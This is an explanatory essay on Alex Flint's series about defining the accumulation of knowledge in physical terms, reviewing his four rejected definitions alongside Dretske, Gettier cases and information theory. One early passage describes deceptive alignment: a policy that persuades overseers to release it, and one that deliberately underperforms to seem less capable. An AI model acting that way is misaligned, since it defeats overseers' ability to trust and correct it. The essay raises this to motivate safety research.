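# Alex Flint's "The accumulation of knowledge": the search for a physical definition of knowledge

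## What Flint asks, and what would count as an answer

*The accumulation of knowledge* (2021) is a series of six posts by Alex Flint, an independent researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in ways that benefit people. Flint published it on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, and on the Alignment Forum, its sister site for technical work. He asks what it takes, physically, for knowledge to build up in some part of the world, when nobody has said in advance which parts are people, animals or machines. Philosophers have mostly asked instead what it takes for a person to know something. Flint tries four definitions, finds a counterexample to each, and ends the series without a definition he accepts.

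### The question

The opening post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), starts with a sealed shipping container in which animals, plants and computers are moving around. Someone points to one region inside it and says that knowledge is accumulating there. Flint asks what this claim means in terms of physics and how anyone could test it. The tester may examine the configuration of the region and of its environment, which is everything else in the container. A configuration is the complete physical arrangement at a given moment. The tester has no hints about where to find a brain or a computer, or how to read what it holds.

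Flint gives two more versions, each more abstract than the last. One uses the Game of Life, the mathematician John Conway's grid of cells, in which a fixed rule makes each cell live or die at the next step depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. Someone marks out a patch of the grid and makes the same claim about it. The other has only a state vector, a list of numbers that a fixed function updates step by step, and the claim is about some of the entries. Nothing in this last version looks like an animal or a machine, but Flint still asks what would make the claim true.

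Flint published the opening post on 24 May 2021 and promised the next four at a rate of one a day, but they took longer. "Knowledge is not just map/territory resemblance" came out some time in the following two and a half weeks, "Knowledge is not just mutual information" on 10 June, "Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers" on 15 June and "Knowledge is not just precipitation of action" on 18 June. A literature review closed the series on 10 July. The titles of the middle four posts name the definitions that Flint rejects: that the region comes to resemble its surroundings, that its configuration comes to carry information about them, that a coarse description of it, such as the zeros and ones of a computer, comes to carry that information, and that the system's actions come to depend more finely on how its surroundings are arranged.

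### Why he wants a definition

Flint's question rests on the hypothesis that an entity needs knowledge of its environment before it can have much power over it. Humans are his main example, and natural selection is another. A genome encodes knowledge of the environment accumulated through selection over many lifetimes, while a brain gathers its knowledge within one, but Flint sees no need for separate theories of the two. In both cases, he recognises knowledge by the capacity it gives for effective, goal-directed action. The hypothesis is only that knowledge is necessary for power, not that it is sufficient. A library contains a great deal of knowledge but has no power over its environment, so a perfect detector of knowledge would still pick out many harmless things along with the dangerous ones.

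The practical worry is about systems that nobody designs in detail. In machine learning, a search process adjusts a policy, the rule that turns a system's inputs into its outputs, until the policy scores well. The engineers then have a policy that works, but little understanding of how it works. Flint imagines a robot vacuum cleaner that has unexpectedly accumulated detailed knowledge of how the people in the house behave. With a good theory of knowledge, its makers might find this out before selling it, or notice it happening afterwards and shut the machine down. They might even limit what it could come to know, to limit its power.

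A more serious case is a policy that comes to understand its training process and picks its outputs to persuade the overseers to release it. Alignment researchers call this deceptive alignment. Asking such a policy what it knows is no use, because its answers are part of the deception. A reader posting as duck_master proposed looking at what a system would bet on. Flint answered that a deceptive system might lose money now to seem less intelligent than it is. He therefore wants a definition that lets an examiner look directly at the system's internals, and he admits that this may be impossible. The wider problem of getting a system to report truthfully what it knows is now called eliciting latent knowledge.

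The same exchange shows that Flint uses "knowledge" in a somewhat special sense. If the vacuum has only recorded videos of its owners, he is less concerned, even though the videos contain the raw data for a sophisticated model of their psychology. If it has worked out that model, he might switch it off. He told another reader that he would be worried about a vacuum with such a model whether or not it ever acted on it. Knowledge in his sense therefore has to be ready for use, and has to be present even if it is never used. These requirements are difficult to combine, because readiness depends on what a system would do in various circumstances, and someone examining its internals may not be able to determine that.

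Flint also has a theoretical motive. The usual model of an agent separates it from its environment and gives it a fixed decision procedure. But actual agents are made of the same stuff as everything around them, and the world can alter their decision procedures. Flint hopes to use knowledge to identify agents without first separating them from their environment. He compares a ball rolling down a hill, a computer finding the square root of two by gradient descent (repeated small corrections towards a better answer) and a team of people building a house. All three tend towards a small set of end states despite disturbances. He thinks only the team accumulates knowledge along the way, and this might be what distinguishes agents from other systems that converge on a target.

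The computer is a less clear case than Flint suggests. After each correction its memory holds a better value for the square root of two, and there is no obvious reason not to count this as gaining knowledge. Any definition that compares a region with its environment will struggle here, because the square root of two is not a part of the environment that could have been different. duck_master gave a similar example of learning with a calculator that 384,384 times 20,201 is 7,764,941,184, which rules out no possible state of the world. Flint's question, as he pursues it, is about knowledge of physical surroundings and mostly excludes mathematical knowledge.

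### What an answer has to satisfy

Flint sets two requirements. First, a definition should give necessary and sufficient conditions for the accumulation of knowledge, such that any entity with goal-directed influence over the future must meet them. Second, it should be stated in terms of physics, saying what it means for knowledge to accumulate within a spatial region without presupposing any particular structure inside or outside that region. The definition may use the terms "agent" and "computer" only if it first defines them, but examples may freely include people and robots.

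He also says he is not trying to provide a practical way to detect or limit the accumulation of knowledge. This is a large concession, because a definition would still count as a success even if nobody could apply it without re-running the whole shipping container thousands of times. It seems a reasonable way to begin, but much more work would be needed to turn a correct definition into something the owner of the robot vacuum could use.

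The first requirement is awkward because "goal-directed influence" is no more a term of physics than "agent" is. Flint uses the phrase to judge definitions but does not include it in them, and by the fifth post describes it as an informal goalpost. Flint judges the definitions largely by example. A definition should sharply distinguish an artifact inscribed with instructions for building advanced technology from an ordinary rock. It should also distinguish the artifact from a video camera that has been drifting through the cosmos and recording since the universe began.

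An exchange under the first post shows why the last contrast is the hard one. A reader, Chris Leong, suggested a measure built on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols. Flint replied that a random string and a string describing the most fundamental laws of physics would both have high complexity. He asked what about the laws gives power to an agent who receives them, when the random string gives none, and called this the core question he was most interested in.

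### Why existing accounts did not satisfy him

Probability theory already offers one account of knowledge. A knower assigns each claim about the world a credence, a number between 0 and 1, in a way that obeys the laws of probability. On seeing evidence E, the knower revises the credence in a hypothesis H by Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

On the Bayesian account, knowledge accumulates as evidence comes in. Flint accepts this as advice for building a knower from scratch, but objects that it does not help anyone recognise a knower that already exists. An engineer might reverse-engineer a neural network and discover that it approximately carries out Bayesian updating, but that would take a lot of work, and the engineer would have to start again with the next network. Flint compares the theory to an assembly manual for one particular desktop computer, which nobody would accept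 as a definition of computation. He makes the same objection to systems of formal logic.

He finds more to use in "Engines of Cognition", an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founding figure in AI alignment. Flint credits the essay as a significant inspiration. It argues from Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that operates a small door in a gas, letting fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other, so that one side heats up and the other cools. If the demon could know the velocities without physically interacting with the molecules, it could turn warm water into electricity and ice cubes, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. Knowledge of a thing therefore requires physical evidence from it. Flint accepts this as showing that information is necessary for knowledge. It does not show that information is sufficient, since the rock and the video camera both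 contain plenty of it.

Flint acknowledges that his understanding of philosophers' work on knowledge comes mainly from one article, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), and he asks better-read people to correct him. Most of the literature in the article starts from the view that knowledge is justified true belief. On that view, a subject S knows a proposition p if and only if p is true, S believes p, and S has justification for believing p. The justification condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses. Someone who feels sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails does not know it, even if the coin does land tails.

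A belief held on good grounds can still be true by luck. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described travellers looking for water on a hot day who see what they take to be water ahead. It is a mirage, but when they reach the place they happen to find water under a rock. They believed there was water there, they had good grounds, and they were right, yet it seems wrong to say that they knew. Philosophers call such examples Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, whose short 1963 paper made them famous.

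One of the many fourth conditions then proposed was that S must not have inferred the belief from anything false. But suppose a man in a park sees a robot in a field that looks exactly like a dog. He believes that there is a dog in the field, and there is a real one, out of sight a few feet from the robot. His belief is true only by luck, even though he simply looked and inferred nothing from a falsehood.

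In 1994 Linda Zagzebski argued that this would go on for ever, and gave a recipe for constructing counterexamples to any proposed fourth condition X. The recipe starts with a subject whose belief is justified and meets X but is false, then changes the case so that the belief is true by chance. Her example of X was the requirement that the subject's faculties work properly in a suitable environment. Mary has good eyesight, looks into the living room and concludes that her husband is sitting there. The man she sees is actually his brother, who looks very like him. In the changed case, her husband is also sitting in the room, but Mary has not seen him. Her belief is now true, but she still doesn't know that her husband is there.

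The recipe needs a false belief that satisfies X, so it does not work against conditions that only true beliefs can meet, such as the requirement that the fact itself cause the belief. But that requirement has other counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a driver who passes through a county full of barn façades and happens to look at the only real barn. The barn causes his belief that he is seeing a barn, but most people's intuition is that he does not know this.

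Flint found all this extremely disappointing. He complains that philosophers care too much about the words "know" and "believe" and spend too long charting positions. Above all, he objects that they start from a subject who has beliefs, while he would start from a mechanistic universe. The formula "S knows that p" supports this last point, since it includes a subject. His complaint about words is weaker. According to the encyclopedia, some theorists do see themselves as analysing a concept, but others are asking what knowledge itself consists of, much as a chemist analyses a sample. Flint's own method of proposing a definition, finding a counterexample and proposing a new definition is also fairly similar to the one he found wearying.

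### Dretske's account, which starts from information

Flint adds that apparently no one in the field was considering an alternative to starting from the subject. This is a mistake, as the article he was using shows. It discusses Fred Dretske, who wanted an account on which a frog or a rat could know things without being able to justify them. Dretske's book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) starts from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. It treats information as an objective commodity, a matter of how events depend on one another, and defines knowledge as belief caused by information. *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) is even closer to Flint's terms. It describes perceptual knowledge as an internal state that depends on information and whose content corresponds to the information producing it.

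The definition of information is exact. A signal r carries the information that some source s has a property F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

where k stands for what the receiver already knows about the source. Suppose a pea lies under one of four cups, and one onlooker already knows that the first two cups are empty. Someone lifts the third, and it is empty. For that onlooker the probability that the pea is under the fourth cup is now 1, so the empty cup carries that information. For an onlooker who knew nothing beforehand the probability is only one in three, and the same event does not carry it. As Jaeger (2004) sets the theory out, what a signal carries is therefore relative to a subject. The subject whom Flint wanted to keep out has come back in through k. This need not make the account circular, since one can trace the background knowledge back, step by step, to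 a state in which there was none. But an examiner who knew only the physics of the cups could not say what information the third one carried to whom.

Dretske's treatment of belief bears more directly on the robot vacuum. He distinguishes information in analog form from information in digital form, and Information Philosopher's *Fred Dretske* gives pictures as the model for analog and statements as the model for digital. A photograph of a cup of coffee shows that the cup has coffee in it, but only along with the cup's colour, its shape and the table it stands on. The sentence "the cup has coffee in it" leaves out those details. For Dretske, the senses deliver information in analog form and belief holds it in digital form, so getting from sensation to belief means discarding information. He regards this loss as the whole point of the step. A system that never discards anything never treats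 two different situations as the same, and so never classifies them. A speedometer needle registers every change of speed, while a warning light that comes on above the limit sorts speeds into two classes by discarding nearly all of that detail.

On this view, a vacuum cleaner that only stores video recordings has reached sensation, and one that also has a model of its owners' habits has taken the next step. Flint drew nearly the same distinction for duck_master, forty years after Dretske's book.

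Dretske's theory may not answer Flint's question. Discarding information is not enough for belief, since a camera that saves one pixel in a thousand discards nearly all of its information without understanding any of it. Dretske therefore also requires the structure holding the information to help control what the system does, which brings action back into the definition. His standard for information is also strict. It requires a probability of 1, so a sensor that is right 99 times in 100 does not meet it. Critics have also doubted that the theory escapes the tradition it was meant to replace. *Knowledge and the regularity theory of information* (1990), an essay in the journal *Synthese*, argues that the account is inadequate as it stands and that there seems to be no way to tighten it without bringing back some theory of justification.

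The main obstacle to meeting Flint's requirements is that Dretske's definition of knowledge still refers to a subject who believes something. Dretske says a good deal about what belief is physically, more than Flint allows for in his complaint. But to apply the account to the shipping container, an examiner would first have to work out which structures inside it are beliefs and what their owners already know, and Flint wanted a definition that doesn't require this information.

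## Knowledge as resemblance or shared information

Three of Flint's four definitions are correspondence accounts, which define knowledge as a match between the state of a region and the state of the world. They differ on what counts as a match.

### Resemblance in a single snapshot

On the simplest definition, knowledge accumulates in a region when the region increasingly resembles the system around it. Flint's example is a sailing ship from a few hundred years ago. Anyone who found paper charts of the nearby coast on board could say that knowledge was accumulating there. An examiner could likewise search the shipping container for a drawing of its contents, and check later whether the drawing had become more accurate.

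Flint makes "looks like" more precise by comparing pixels. The examiner takes a map and an aerial picture of the same place, converts both to greyscale, and plots the brightness of each point on the map against that of the same point in the picture. If knowing one brightness helps to predict the other, the map resembles the place. The method also applies to cells in the Game of Life and to figurines on a military planning table, whose positions the examiner can plot against those of the real buildings or people.

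The method fails when the chart is a computer file. The memory cells still depend on the shape of the coast, but in a compressed file no cell represents a particular stretch of coast, so the plot shows nothing. Flint concludes that no measure of resemblance based on a single configuration can give both necessary and sufficient conditions for the accumulation of knowledge.

His example does not establish quite that much. Chloe Thompson, a reader of Flint's opening post, proposed a measure that also needs only one snapshot:

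K(x) − K(x | r)

Here x is a description of the coast and r is the content of the region. K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, and K(x | r) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it receives r as input. If r is a compressed chart, a short decompression program can produce x from it, so K(x) − K(x | r) is large and the measure detects the chart. Thompson soon noticed that the measure does not account for the program's running time, and that its average over many cases is close to ordinary mutual information, so it shares the problems of Flint's next definition.

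A single snapshot also cannot distinguish a chart based on the coast from marks that match it by luck. Thompson was willing to count a dot drawn at random on a map as knowledge if it happened to fall in the right place. Anyone who disagrees has to ask what the region would have contained if the coast had been different, which requires looking at more than one configuration.

### Mutual information over many runs

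Flint's second definition does this. Knowledge accumulates in a region R when its mutual information with the environment E increases:

I(R;E) = H(R) + H(E) − H(R,E)

H(R) is the region's entropy, the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify its configuration. H(E) is the environment's entropy, and H(R,E) is the entropy of the two together. If knowing one configuration answers some of the questions about the other, identifying both together takes fewer questions than identifying each separately. The mutual information is this difference in bits, and it is zero when the region and environment are independent.

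Entropy is defined for a probability distribution, not for a single configuration. The examiner therefore has to set up the container many times with its contents in different places, let it run each time, and count how often each configuration of the region occurs with each configuration of the environment.

Flint's example is a computer with a camera that scans the container for an object and records where it is. Suppose the object is on the left shelf in half of the runs and on the right shelf in the other half, and nothing else varies. Before the scan, the computer's memory is the same in every run, so H(R) = 0, H(E) = 1 and H(R,E) = 1, and the mutual information is 0. After the scan, all three entropies are 1, because one yes-or-no question is now enough to find out both where the object is and what the memory holds. The mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. It would still be 1 bit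 if the computer compressed its record or wrote it backwards, so this definition handles the case where the resemblance definition failed.

Mutual information is symmetric, so I(R;E) = I(E;R) (Tulsiani, *Information and Coding Theory*, lecture notes, 2025). When the computer gains a bit of information about the rest of the container, the rest of the container gains a bit about the computer. This is odd for a measure of knowledge, because we would want to say that the computer has found the object, not the reverse.

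### The computer's case and the orbiting rock

Flint himself objects that the light entering the camera also falls on everything else in view of the object, including the computer's case. A photon that hits the case may excite an electron or break a chemical bond. Over time these marks accumulate a lot of mutual information with the object's position, so by this definition the case seems to have as much knowledge as the computer inside it. Flint makes the same point about a rock orbiting the Earth, which acquires a great deal of mutual information with human affairs from the photons that bounce off the planet.

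It may seem that such faint marks could not add up to much. Suppose each one leans one way when the object is on the left shelf and the other way when it is on the right, but is correct only 51% of the time. A single mark then carries

1 + 0.51 log₂ 0.51 + 0.49 log₂ 0.49 ≈ 0.0003 bits

about the shelf. But the marks accumulate. If their errors are independent, a thousand of them together carry about a quarter of a bit, and ten thousand carry about nine tenths. With 100,000 marks, about 51,000 lean left when the object is on the left, and about 49,000 when it is on the right. Random variation in this count is typically about 160, so a majority vote gives the wrong shelf in fewer than one run in a billion. The case then holds almost the whole bit, just as the computer does.

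Vikrant Varma, a research engineer at DeepMind, objected that this depends on how much one knows about everything else that affects the photons. If the background is uncertain, the marks are noisy and may carry no information. Varma compared this to the one-time pad, a cipher that combines each bit of a message with a secret random bit, the key. The coded bit is 0 if the two are the same and 1 if they differ. Without the key, the coded bit gives no information about the message.

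Whether this rescues the definition depends on the kind of noise. The example already includes noise that affects each mark independently, which is why each mark is right only 51% of the time. This noise averages out, so adding more of it only means that more marks are needed. If each mark were right 50.01% of the time, the case would need about a billion marks instead of 100,000, and an ordinary lamp emits far more photons than that every second.

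Adding more marks may not help if an unknown factor affects all of them. Suppose someone secretly tosses a coin before each run and, on heads, reverses the lean of every mark. The count is then equally likely to be near 51,000 or near 49,000 whichever shelf the object is on, and no number of marks will help. This is a real counterpart of the one-time pad, but only if the case has no record of the coin toss. Tulsiani gives an example with the same structure, in which two random bits share no information until one learns whether they are equal, and then share a full bit. The likely shared factors in a real container, such as which lamp is on, would leave their own marks on the case. So I think Varma's objection shows that the case could fail to accumulate information, but not that it usually would.

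Riedel and Zurek (2010), in *Quantum Darwinism in an Everyday Environment*, studied a similar case. They used the quantum version of the formula above to calculate how much information scattered light carries about a small sphere that may be in either of two places. They found that one microsecond of sunlight imprints the location of a dust grain a thousandth of a millimetre across about 100 million times in the scattered photons. When light arrives equally from all directions, noise prevents any usable copies, because the photons' directions are already completely random. Riedel and Zurek call this case very unnatural. In *Redundant Information from Thermal Illumination* (2011), they found that light from a larger part of the sky makes fewer copies, in line with earlier evidence that initial randomness slows the formation of records without stopping it.

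The problem extends beyond light. According to *The correlation production in thermodynamics* (2018), the second law of thermodynamics is equivalent to the statement that the mutual information between a system and its environment keeps increasing until they reach equilibrium. On Flint's second definition, a cooling cup of coffee would then accumulate knowledge of the kitchen.

### Can the definition exclude the rock?

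Two readers suggested that information of this kind is too delicate to count as knowledge. Adam Shimi expected the case's information to disappear if the examiner measured less precisely, while the computer's would survive. Jemist similarly noted that moving a rock on the moon a couple of atoms to the left would change the marks it ends up with, but a ship moved by the same amount would draw the same chart.

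These suggestions exclude many accidental records, but not all. Sunlight fades wallpaper except where a picture hangs, and the unfaded rectangle shows where the picture was. Anyone can see it from across the room, and it would look the same if the wall had been a few atoms to the left. The wallpaper has stable, easily visible information about the picture, but few people would say it knows anything.

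duck_master took the opposite view and accepted that the rock has knowledge. On this view, what an object knows depends on the level of detail at which one considers it. As a quantum object, the rock knows about human affairs, while as an ordinary large object it knows only such things as roughly what it is made of and how its biggest cracks formed. Another reader, TAG, asked how knowledge could then ever be absent. duck_master replied that an object always has some knowledge, but can lack knowledge of a particular fact.

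This is consistent, but it doesn't meet Flint's requirement that the information also be ready for use. duck_master then proposed that knowledge is ready for use when its representation is simple enough. He gave a good counterexample, a computer that stores only cryptographic hashes, which are scrambled codes that are easy to compute from the data but infeasible to reverse. Flint doubted that simplicity was the answer. Notches on wood that record the moon's path over many nights are very simple, but they don't give their owner what a textbook of Newtonian mechanics does, even if the textbook is a PDF with a much more complicated physical form.

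In physics, too, information can be present but inaccessible. Strasberg (2026) argues in *Redundant Records of the Past* that, according to calculations, light scattered by very small objects can contain many copies of information that people still cannot use, because the information lies in tiny phase differences that the eye does not detect. Larger objects also affect the light's brightness and colour, which people can easily see. Counting bits, or even copies of them, does not show whether people can use the information.

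### Self-knowledge

Flint also wants to recognise systems that learn about themselves, such as a computer that uses an electron microscope to draw a circuit diagram of its own processor. Here the formula gives

I(R;R) = H(R) + H(R) − H(R) = H(R)

whether or not the region contains any model of itself. Comparing the region with the whole system does not help, because the whole system includes the region and the answer is again H(R). A rock is, as Flint puts it, "a perfect map of itself".

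He adds that this quantity is constant over time, which does not follow, because it is constant only if H(R) is. *Entropy production as correlation between system and reservoir* (2009) notes that the entropy of a part generally changes even when the entropy of the whole does not. In the computer's search, for example, the memory has an entropy of 0 bits before the scan and 1 bit afterwards, so the computer's "self-knowledge" rises by 1 bit when it learns which shelf the object is on. The correction makes the definition look worse, since it now implies a gain in self-knowledge where there was none.

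Shimi suggested a partial solution: looking for a part of the computer that gains information about the whole. This works if the examiner compares the memory with the processor, which are separate regions, and if the processor's circuits differ from run to run. If the circuits are always the same, their entropy is zero, and no diagram can share any information with them.

### Digital abstraction layers

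Flint's third definition tries to keep the useful information in the computer's memory while excluding the stray marks on its case. In *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, he considers ways of sorting a system's detailed configurations into groups. Let x(t) be the detailed configuration at time t, and f(x(t)) the group it belongs to. The grouping is a digital abstraction layer if there is a fixed rule g such that

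f(x(t+1)) = g(f(x(t)))

In other words, the present group is enough to predict the next group, and no further detail is needed.

The electrons in a computer memory cell can be arranged in a huge number of ways, but these arrangements fall into two groups, high and low. Someone who knows the group of every cell knows which instruction comes next and what it will do, without knowing where any electron is. In DNA, the arrangements of atoms fall into four groups, the bases A, C, G and T, so each position holds two bits. Flint's third example is a pattern in the Game of Life that runs the Game of Life on a larger scale, with thousands of ordinary cells making up each large one. The large cells follow the usual rule, so their on-off pattern is enough to predict the next one. Most groupings do not allow this kind of prediction. For example, someone who knows only whether each row has an odd or even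 number of live cells cannot work out whether that number will be odd or even at the next step.

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, developed a mathematical theory of levels of this kind, using probabilities instead of a strict rule. In their example, a program sets c = a + b, and the value of c depends on a and b but not on the spins of the electrons in the transistors. They also found that a system's self-contained levels form a nested hierarchy. This is a problem for Flint because his definition does not specify which level to use. In a deterministic closed system, his condition is satisfied even when each detailed configuration is its own group, and the third definition then becomes equivalent to the second.

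Flint proposes that knowledge is mutual information between the groups in a region's digital abstraction layer and the detailed configuration of the whole system. He says this covers computers, genomes and synapses while ruling out the stray marks. But as stated, his condition doesn't cover the computer. If the memory starts blank in every run and each group depends only on the one before, the memory goes through the same sequence every time, wherever the object is. The condition has to let the next group also depend on outside input, such as the camera's signal.

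The repaired definition again counts the computer's case as having knowledge. If the marks on the case are broken bonds that stay broken, the examiner can sort its configurations into two groups, according to whether more marks lean left or right. New photons count as input, and once they stop arriving, the present group predicts the next one perfectly because nothing changes. The group also gives almost the whole bit of information about the shelf. To exclude this grouping as unnatural, the definition would have to say which groupings are natural, and for whom.

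A reader, bubblyworld, found another problem. Flint had hoped to explain self-knowledge as growing mutual information between a system's groups and its own detailed configurations. But the detailed configuration always determines the group, so their mutual information is simply the entropy of the group:

I(f(R);R) = H(f(R))

Flint conceded the point and said he had overlooked it. It also affects his main definition, which compares the groups with the detailed configuration of "the whole system". If the whole system includes the region, the mutual information is again H(f(R)). By this definition, a computer with its lens cap on would gain a million bits of knowledge by filling its memory with a million random bits from an internal noise source. Comparing the groups with the environment alone would fix this, and Flint does so in his example of the computer and the object.

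### The data recorder

Flint's own counterexample still holds after all these repairs. A data recorder that simply stores every image from its camera has at least as much mutual information with its environment as a machine that uses the same images to build a model of its surroundings. If the machine then deletes the images and keeps only the model, its knowledge under this definition decreases or, at best, stays the same.

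This follows from a theorem, the data processing inequality. Let W be the state of the world, D the stored data, and M a model that the machine computes from D without looking at the world again. Then

I(W;M) ≤ I(W;D)

Tulsiani's proof is short. Write H(W | D) for the number of questions about the world that remain, on average, for someone who has the data. Adding the model does not reduce this number, since the model contains nothing about the world that was not in the data. Taking the data away and leaving only the model cannot reduce it either. So at least as many questions remain for someone who has only the model:

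H(W | D) = H(W | D,M) ≤ H(W | M)

Subtracting each side from H(W) gives the theorem. It holds for any method of computation, however clever.

Flint says that replacing the data with a model would always count as a net decrease in knowledge. This is slightly too strong, because a model can keep everything relevant to a particular question. If someone tosses a coin many times to find out which of two possible biases it has, the number of heads carries as much information about the bias as the full list of tosses. Even then, the computation adds no information. A robot vacuum that spent all night turning a month of video into an accurate model of its owners' habits would finish with no more information about them than when it started.

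Dretske would not count this loss against the model, because he thought a computer that only passed information along would be "merely a sophisticated transducer". The theorem also does not account for the work needed to extract an answer from the data. For this reason, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) treats the theorem as an apparent paradox. It instead measures information for observers with limited computing power, and for them a computation can create information.

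## Knowledge as a change in what a system can do

Flint bases his fourth definition on action, because stored data and a model computed from it differ in what they let a system do. With this definition, he tries to make precise the informal standard he used to judge the other three.

### Learning as commitment

Flint's first example is a computer that scans the sky for a satellite to send it a message. Each radio observation is noisy, so the computer combines many of them to estimate the satellite's position. It has enough power for only one transmission. Before it starts scanning, it has a good chance of eventually finding the satellite, wherever the satellite is. Just before it transmits, it will succeed only if the satellite is at the estimated position. By learning, the computer has gone from doing fairly well in every case to doing very well in one case and failing in the others.

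Flint finds this counter-intuitive, since people usually think of knowledge as making them more flexible. His second example is someone who grows up in a community that bans technology and then struggles to find food, housing and health care in the modern world. After a stranger teaches them to use a search engine, they cope better in many circumstances, but worse in any world where search engines exist and give false answers. Flint adds that there are far more physical arrangements of the world in which search engines are wrong than in which they are right. He concludes that knowledge necessarily comes with a loss of robustness, and suggests measuring knowledge by how sensitive a system's expected performance is to the state of its environment.

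"Necessarily" seems too strong, because a newcomer who also learns to check search results against a neighbour's advice may do no worse where search engines are bad. The loss also depends on counting every physical arrangement equally. If we weight them by how likely they are, the newcomer has become more robust.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied agents that have to make good decisions after their environment changes, for example when noise is added or objects are moved. They proved that if an agent's decisions stay close to the best possible ones across a large enough set of changes, an approximate causal model of the environment can be reconstructed from those decisions. If the agent's decisions are always the best possible, the model is exact. This result implies that an agent needs more knowledge to be more robust, which looks like the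 opposite of Flint's claim.

The two claims are compatible because they concern different changes. In the idealised case that Richens and Everitt start from, the agent knows what has changed. In Flint's example, the satellite moves after the computer has finished looking. Knowledge of the satellite's position becomes useless once it moves, but knowledge of how satellites move helps to find it again. Flint's measure is designed for the first kind of knowledge and has trouble with the second.

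### The kidnapping test

To sharpen the definition, Flint imagines a go-kart whose computer uses a camera to estimate the shape of the next bend and plan its steering. Just as the kart enters a right-hand bend, someone freezes the world, swaps in a left-hand bend and unfreezes it. The kart takes the new bend badly, because it needs several observations to register the change and is already partly committed to turning right. It would have taken the same left-hand bend well if it had approached it normally.

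Flint generalises this into a test. He "kidnaps" a system from its environment, puts it in a similar one, and compares its performance there with what it would have achieved if it had been there from the start. He repeats this for many similar environments. As a formula, the kidnapping test is

K(t) = average over e of [P(e) − P(e₀ → e, t)]

where e₀ is the original environment and e is one of the others. P(e) is the performance of a system that started in e, and P(e₀ → e, t) is the performance in e of a system that someone moved there from e₀ at time t.

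Suppose the satellite has four possible positions, and the tracker succeeds 90% of the time in each of them when it starts from scratch. The tracker locks on to the satellite in position 1, and someone then moves the satellite to position 2, 3 or 4 before the transmission. The tracker now always fails, so K = 0.9 − 0 = 0.9. If the satellite moves before the scan begins, the tracker still succeeds 90% of the time, so K = 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. K therefore rises from 0 to 0.9 as the tracker locates the satellite.

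A simpler kart drives straight until it bumps into a wall, makes a small correction and carries on. It behaves the same way in a left-hand bend whether or not someone has just swapped the bend, so K = 0. Flint then adds a data recorder to this kart. The kart's steering ignores the recordings, so K is still 0, and the fourth definition is correct in the case where the third failed.

The wall-bumping kart still gets round the course, so success on a task does not by itself establish much knowledge. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) make this point precise in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They prove that whenever an agent can keep itself and its environment within some set of acceptable states, an observer can consistently interpret it as having beliefs about the environment and updating them. But those beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop has no internal states to change,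 so the observer can only give it one unchanging belief, that everything is within the acceptable range. The kart is much closer to the doorstop than to a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, so a score of zero is appropriate for it.

Flint does not consider how the test treats mistakes, and it treats them badly. Suppose the satellite is at position 1 but the tracker has locked on to position 2. Moving the satellite to position 2 now makes the tracker succeed, while in positions 3 and 4 it fails:

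K = [(0.9 − 1) + 0.9 + 0.9] / 3 ≈ 0.57

The tracker gets a fairly high score for knowledge although it is wrong about the only thing it is looking for, because the test measures how far a system has committed to an answer, whether or not that answer is true.

The measure K also responds to changes unrelated to learning. Suppose the wall-bumping kart starts on a steep course that drains its battery, while the other courses are flat. A kart that starts on a flat course finishes it 90% of the time, but one that arrives with a nearly empty battery finishes only 20% of the time. Then K = 0.7, so the drained battery counts as knowledge.

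General skills cause the reverse problem, because the test misses knowledge that is useful everywhere. Suppose the planning kart's first course has many bends and the other courses have few, so the kart learns more there about how its tyres grip. On one of the other courses, a kart that started there finishes 60% of the time, while the better-practised newcomer from the first course finishes 80% of the time, so K = −0.2. If all the courses gave equal practice, the skill would cancel out and K would be 0.

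One could require performance to improve in the original environment as well as get worse elsewhere. This excludes the mistaken tracker and the drained battery, which do worse in both. But a leather shoe gradually moulds to its owner's foot, until it fits that foot better than a new shoe would and fits other feet worse. It passes both parts of the test, yet few people would say it knows the foot. The extra requirement also doesn't solve the problem of general skills.

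### The chart that nobody used

Another reason Flint rejects the definition is that it misses knowledge nobody uses. In the example from his first post, a sailing ship's crew draws an accurate chart of a coast, but the ship sinks before anyone uses it. Nobody's actions depend on the chart, so comparing the ship's performance in different environments wouldn't reveal the knowledge. But anyone who had gone on board would have seen an accurate chart being drawn. Flint thinks it would be strange to deny that this was knowledge merely because nobody used it later.

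The natural reply is that the chart would have helped if the ship had stayed afloat. Rohin Shah summarised Flint's series in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2021), an issue of his alignment research newsletter, and a reader asked why such counterfactuals could not fix the definition. Shah suspected that Flint would find it unclear what a counterfactual is, given only a closed physical system and a region within it.

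This doubt applies equally to the kidnapping test, which already depends on what would happen if a right-hand bend became a left-hand one. If the examiner may replace the bend, it is hard to see why the examiner may not remove the storm that sank the ship. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) measures how an agent and its environment affect each other by intervening on each of them. It explicitly includes the boundary between the two, the scale of observation and the length of time over which to follow the effects in the specification of the experiment. Flint could specify these too, but his definition would then depend on the examiner's choices.

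Imagining the ship without the storm is also enough only if the crew would have steered by the chart. If they were drawing it for an office at home and sailing by eye, the examiner has to imagine a reader as well. Another reader of Flint's post objected that someone could board the ship and find an accurate chart, but someone could also open the go-kart's data recorder and find accurate recordings. Both objects therefore contain knowledge if possible readers count, and neither does if only actual use counts. The commenter thought the difference might be how much computation a reader needs before the record can improve a decision.

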